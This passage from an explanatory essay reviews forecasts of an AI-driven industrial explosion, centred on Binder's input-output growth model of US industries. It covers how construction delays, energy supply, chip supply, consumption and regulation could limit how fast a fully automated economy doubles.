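The second stage begins when robots can do every physical job, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced value equal to about 48% of its physical capital. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. They think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less, even after allowing for construction delays and the cost of robots.

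Their other method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, and pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes the robot. A fast-growing economy would have to build new factories constantly, which raises the payback estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human design and management bring it back down to about one year.

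Binder helped suggest the first method, so his own similar result is not fully independent confirmation.

Growth could then accelerate as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Based on experience in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. The whole series adds up to six years. Like Yudkowsky's series, it leads to runaway growth only if no fixed delay keeps the doublings from getting ever shorter.

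They expect the last stage to be nanotechnology, with doubling times of days or weeks. Besides fruit flies, they point to rats, which can double their numbers in about six weeks.

### The Von Neumann growth rate

Binder's 2026 series replaces such rough estimates with data on what each industry needs from the others. His calculation is based on an idea from John von Neumann, which can be explained with an example of just two industries.

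Suppose an economy makes only machinery and buildings, and machines do all the work. Each industry needs a certain stock of capital for every dollar of output a year:

| Yearly output | Machinery needed | Buildings needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 of machinery | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| $1 of buildings | $0.75 | $0.50 |

Making $300 of machinery and $100 of buildings a year takes $375 of machinery (300 × 1 + 100 × 0.75) and $125 of buildings (300 × 0.25 + 100 × 0.5). If the economy keeps all its output as new capital, both stocks grow at 80% a year. The mix stays the same, so this growth can continue.

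An economy that made $200 of machinery and $200 of buildings a year would need $350 of machinery and $150 of buildings to do so. Its machinery would grow by only 57% a year and its buildings by 133%, so many of the new buildings would stand empty for lack of machines. No mix can sustain growth faster than 80% a year, which is called the Von Neumann growth rate. New capital starts producing at once in this example, so growth compounds continuously, and at that rate the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.87 years.

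Real industries also use up materials, and their capital wears out. With *x* as a list of every industry's output, the full condition is

***x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx***

The table *A* lists the inputs that industries use up, *D* lists the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* lists the capital that industries need. This *A* is a table, unlike the single number in Hanson's model. A computer finds the one growth rate *g* at which every industry can grow together with nothing left over. In the example, *A* and *D* are zero and *B* holds the four numbers above.

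### Results from 398 industries

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this to 398 US industries, using government tables of what each bought from the others in 2017. He adds roads, water systems and public power companies, which brings total capital to about $34 trillion.

In a fully automated economy, robots and computers take the place of workers. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000. Working almost nonstop at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The computing figures use a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight GPUs could then replace about 130 people who work ordinary hours. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data center. If each worker cost $70,000 a year, it would pay for itself in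 under three weeks.

The table shows yearly growth rates. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants used as now | Emergency operation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and installation take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
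| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

In an emergency such as a war, plants run day and night but still stop for maintenance. Binder expects robots to do somewhat better. With delays included and all output reinvested, the economy would then double in 9 to 14 months.

Countries differ less than one might expect. With coarser tables and free labor, Binder gets an average of 0.54 for 16 rich countries, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. He leaves out Ireland and the United Kingdom because their figures look unreliable.

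Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17.1% in the growing economy, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robots would make up only 1.4% of output and data centers 0.5%. If both robots and the computing behind each worker cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the annual growth rate in emergency operation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 before accounting for delays. The economy would still double every 18 months at that rate.

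### How delays slow growth

A simple equation shows why a delay costs more when growth is fast. Suppose capital produces new capital at a yearly rate *r*, but each new piece takes *L* years to install. The capital installed today comes from what the economy could produce *L* years ago:

**d*K*/d*t* = *rK*(*t* − *L*)**

If capital grows at a steady rate *g*, the stock *L* years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gL*). Therefore

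***g* = *r*e^(−*gL*)**

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes the stock of *L* years ago smaller compared with today's. The table gives doubling times for capital like Binder's and for capital ten times as productive.

| Delay *L* | Doubling time, *r* = 0.8 | Doubling time, *r* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 years | 0.09 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 0.29 years |
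| 1 year | 1.4 years | 0.43 years |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 0.68 years |

Capital that is ten times as productive doubles ten times as fast if it can be built without delay, but less than three times as fast if building it takes two years. Better machines therefore speed up growth less and less unless construction also gets faster.

Construction slows growth by the average time materials wait in an unfinished building, which is about half the construction time because builders add materials throughout. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so its materials waited about three months on average. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. He also tries two years for all buildings and six months for all equipment, which is closer to what chipmakers experience. In emergency operation, before allowing for costlier mining and energy, the longer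 waits reduce the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. At that rate, output could double about every 18 months, even if every factory in the economy took as long to build as a chip fab.

### Production without people

These rates assume that robots copy the methods of 2017, which suited expensive workers and cheap loans. Binder later worked out how much faster the economy could grow by reorganizing production with technology that exists or once existed. He considered four changes:

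- Companies no longer need offices, driver's cabs, payroll departments or anything else that is there only for human workers.
- AI manages average plants more like the best ones.
- Builders choose cheaper machines and structures that wear out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so most of that life is worth very little.
- Factories use more workers and fewer machines, because a robot worker costs only about 8% of a human wage.

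Leaving out what only people need gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, assuming AI has shortened construction times. Making all four changes gives a rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year.

Binder also included the production methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as options in the model. Older factories used less capital per ton of product because wages were low. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers can be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five if it needs far less machinery and the workers are robots. With the old methods and the first three changes, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

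The evidence for these gains is uneven. An automated mine clearly needs no office block. But the engineering limits on how far each kind of capital could become cheaper and less durable came from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them. The shorter delays also hold only if regulation adds no time and builders match the quickest projects so far. The evidence for a doubling in eight months is much stronger than the evidence for a doubling in four months.

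### Growing out of today's economy

Growth would take time to reach these rates after full automation, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* first treats this transition as an investment problem. If investors put 13% of US output into a robot economy that reinvests everything it makes, total output doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. The size of the initial investment matters fairly little because the robot economy soon grows mostly from its own output.

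A more detailed model with 71 industries computes the fastest growth path that never lets consumption fall below its present level. The output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Power companies take longest to expand because they are already large and need a lot of capital, so Binder uses their output to measure the growth of the whole economy. In emergency operation, that output doubles in 2.4 years without delays and in about four years with realistic delays. If people save half of total output and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

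Tearing down unneeded shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most. The number of robots grows from almost none to tens of millions in the first few years and to hundreds of millions by the eighth year.

### Why energy is the tightest sector

Each industry has a payback time, which is how long it would take to make all of its own product that goes into doubling its capacity. A steel industry can't double before it has made the steel for a second steel industry. The longest payback time in the economy therefore sets an upper limit on growth. Binder calculated these times for an economy without offices and other human needs:

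| Industry | Payback, present energy | Payback, all-electric with solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

These times may explain why Hanson expected such fast growth. A machine shop can do as much machining as went into building it within weeks, but it also needs buildings, metals and power from other industries. When the model includes these, the economy grows at a rate of 1.15 a year and doubles in seven months. With solar power, the rate falls to 0.48 a year and doubling takes 17 months.

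The economy would need something like solar power fairly soon. Binder estimates that building four times today's capital would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. His first estimate for solar power includes only four hours of storage. He agreed with a reader who pointed out that this was too little for a reliable supply.

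Metals are less of a problem. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the amount of capital would require mining about as much copper again, from poorer ores. If the economy were ten times its current size, mining a ton of copper would take about 3.3 times as much equipment as it does today. But aluminum can replace copper in most wiring, and mining is a small part of the economy.

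Better technology could make solar power grow far faster. Today's panels are heavy because they have to last 25 years. Binder designed one to last a single year, a plastic film of about 100 grams per square meter that robots roll out and staple to the ground. With batteries and a 1,000 km power line, the system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as went into building it. Including the factories and delays, he estimated that energy supply could double in ten days to a month. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet mass-produces and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, so it is better evidence about physical limits than about the first years of an automated economy.

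### Would chips be the bottleneck?

One reader of the series thought that advanced chips were more likely than energy to hold back the growth of physical capital, because doubling chip production every year with current technology would be difficult. The reader still expected very fast growth and suggested that chips might become the limit only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that an industry with long delays can compensate by building more.

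The claim that robots would need only a small share of computing power depends on how much each robot needs. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so it could run two robots at Carlsmith's central estimate. (Binder's server figure implies nearly four, because it uses a higher advertised speed.) At two robots per H100, the roughly 300 million robots that might exist eight years after full automation would need 150 million H100e. The world could have about 1 billion H100e by the end of 2030 if ASML's plans work out.

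Suppose the industry then adds 600 million H100e a year, and raises that amount by 60% each year through more EUV machines and better chips. If the number of robots doubles every year from 300 million, they would need all the world's computing power after about ten years. If chips stop improving and only the number of EUV machines grows, by 15% a year, the robots would reach that point after about five years. Either way, chips would not prevent the first few doublings.

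Robots would instead be short of chips from the start if each one needed 100 times as much computing, which is still within Carlsmith's range. The first 300 million robots would then need 15 billion H100e, 15 times what the world is likely to have in 2030. The same shortage would occur if AI companies kept nine tenths of the supply for other work. The amount of computing needed per worker is therefore the most important number in the dispute, and one of the least certain.

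Binder's point about delays holds up better. If the economy grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, an industry that has to commit resources *L* years in advance needs e^(0.8*L*) times the share of current output that it would need without the delay. That factor is 5 for two years, 25 for four and 122 for six. Suppose computing hardware would take 1% of output if it were instantly available. A two-year delay would raise this to 5%, which is feasible. A six-year delay would raise it to 122%, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow.

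But only a small part of the money has to be spent so early. EUV machines cost about 2% as much as the data centers they supply in a year. Even with a six-year delay, they would take only about 2.4% of output (1% × 2% × 122). Binder is right that an economy this rich could pay for a lot of spare chipmaking capacity.

It is less clear that the economy could turn the money into the right machines. Binder's tables measure machinery in dollars, and when an industry doubles, the model assumes that it makes twice as much of everything it sells. If the output of the larger industry that includes ASML doubles while ASML's own output grows by only the 30% planned for 2027, the industry average won't show the shortage. The data on capital are coarser still, covering only about 70 broad industries, so the model gives a chip fab the average capital per dollar of output for its whole branch of manufacturing.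 Binder acknowledged that a larger sector could hide a chip bottleneck and said he would look into it.

Full automation would answer part of this objection, because robots able to do every job could end the shortage of skilled workers at ASML and TSMC. Chips are therefore most likely to limit growth early, while the work still depends on a few thousand specialists. After that, they would limit growth only if some step was slow for physical reasons. Binder later wrote that robots and chips might constrain growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyze from basic physics.

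His faster estimates also make some favorable assumptions about chips. They assume that AI cuts the time to process an advanced wafer from 90 days to 30, whereas today's hot lots take six or seven weeks. If growth is 1.5 a year and the time stays at 90 days, fabs have to start 28% more wafers than in his model, which makes that growth harder but doesn't prevent it. He also sets the delay for the computing sector to zero, which leaves out the time needed to build data centers.

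Another reader asked whether only the most advanced chips would be a bottleneck. EUV lithography may be hard to expand, but older plants are simpler and more numerous. Most of the chips inside a robot body control motors, sensors and power, and don't need the latest process. Older plants could also supply some of the computing power. If TSMC's 7 nm lines made only A100s, they could add roughly 29 million H100e each year, enough to run 58 million more robots at Carlsmith's central estimate, provided there was enough memory for the chips.

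### From a possible rate to a likely one

A Von Neumann growth rate is how fast an economy would grow if it reinvested everything. One reader questioned whether there would be enough demand for the output, asking who would buy a car every other day. Others answered that the machines' owners could always find uses for them, such as an arms race.

A standard economic model gives a rough idea of how much people would choose to consume. If *g* is the fastest possible growth, the chosen rate is

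**(*g* − *ρ*) ÷ *η***

where *ρ* measures impatience and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With *ρ* at 0.1 and *η* at 1.5, a possible rate of 0.59 becomes about 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 14 months to a little over two years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. People now consume about four fifths. He expects competition to push reinvestment up, because a country that saves more soon has a much larger industry than its rivals. Nobody knows how people would save in such an economy, but consumption seems more likely to double or triple the doubling time than to prevent fast growth.

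Regulation could have a larger effect. Binder thinks bans would fail because an automated economy could start almost anywhere and would make its hosts very rich. That argument is weakest for advanced chips. Because ASML and TSMC have so few rivals, a handful of governments can control who gets the chips and the machines that make them, as the export controls on China show. A country that allowed robots could still struggle to get the chips to run them, at least until it could make its own.

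Full automation is the largest assumption. Binder argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. This works if most people can learn the remaining task. But very few people can do a task like making ASML's mirrors, and an economy that still needed such people for its chips could run short of them long before it had grown 20-fold.

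Binder accepts that today's AI is not close to doing all human work, and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. That is mostly fair, though a forecaster could also expect full automation and think governments or owners would choose slower growth.

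In the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion to be possible but had said very little about how likely it was. The criticism is sound, because the input-output tables show what American industry could do with unlimited robot labor, but not when robots will be able to do the work or whether anyone will let them do all of it.
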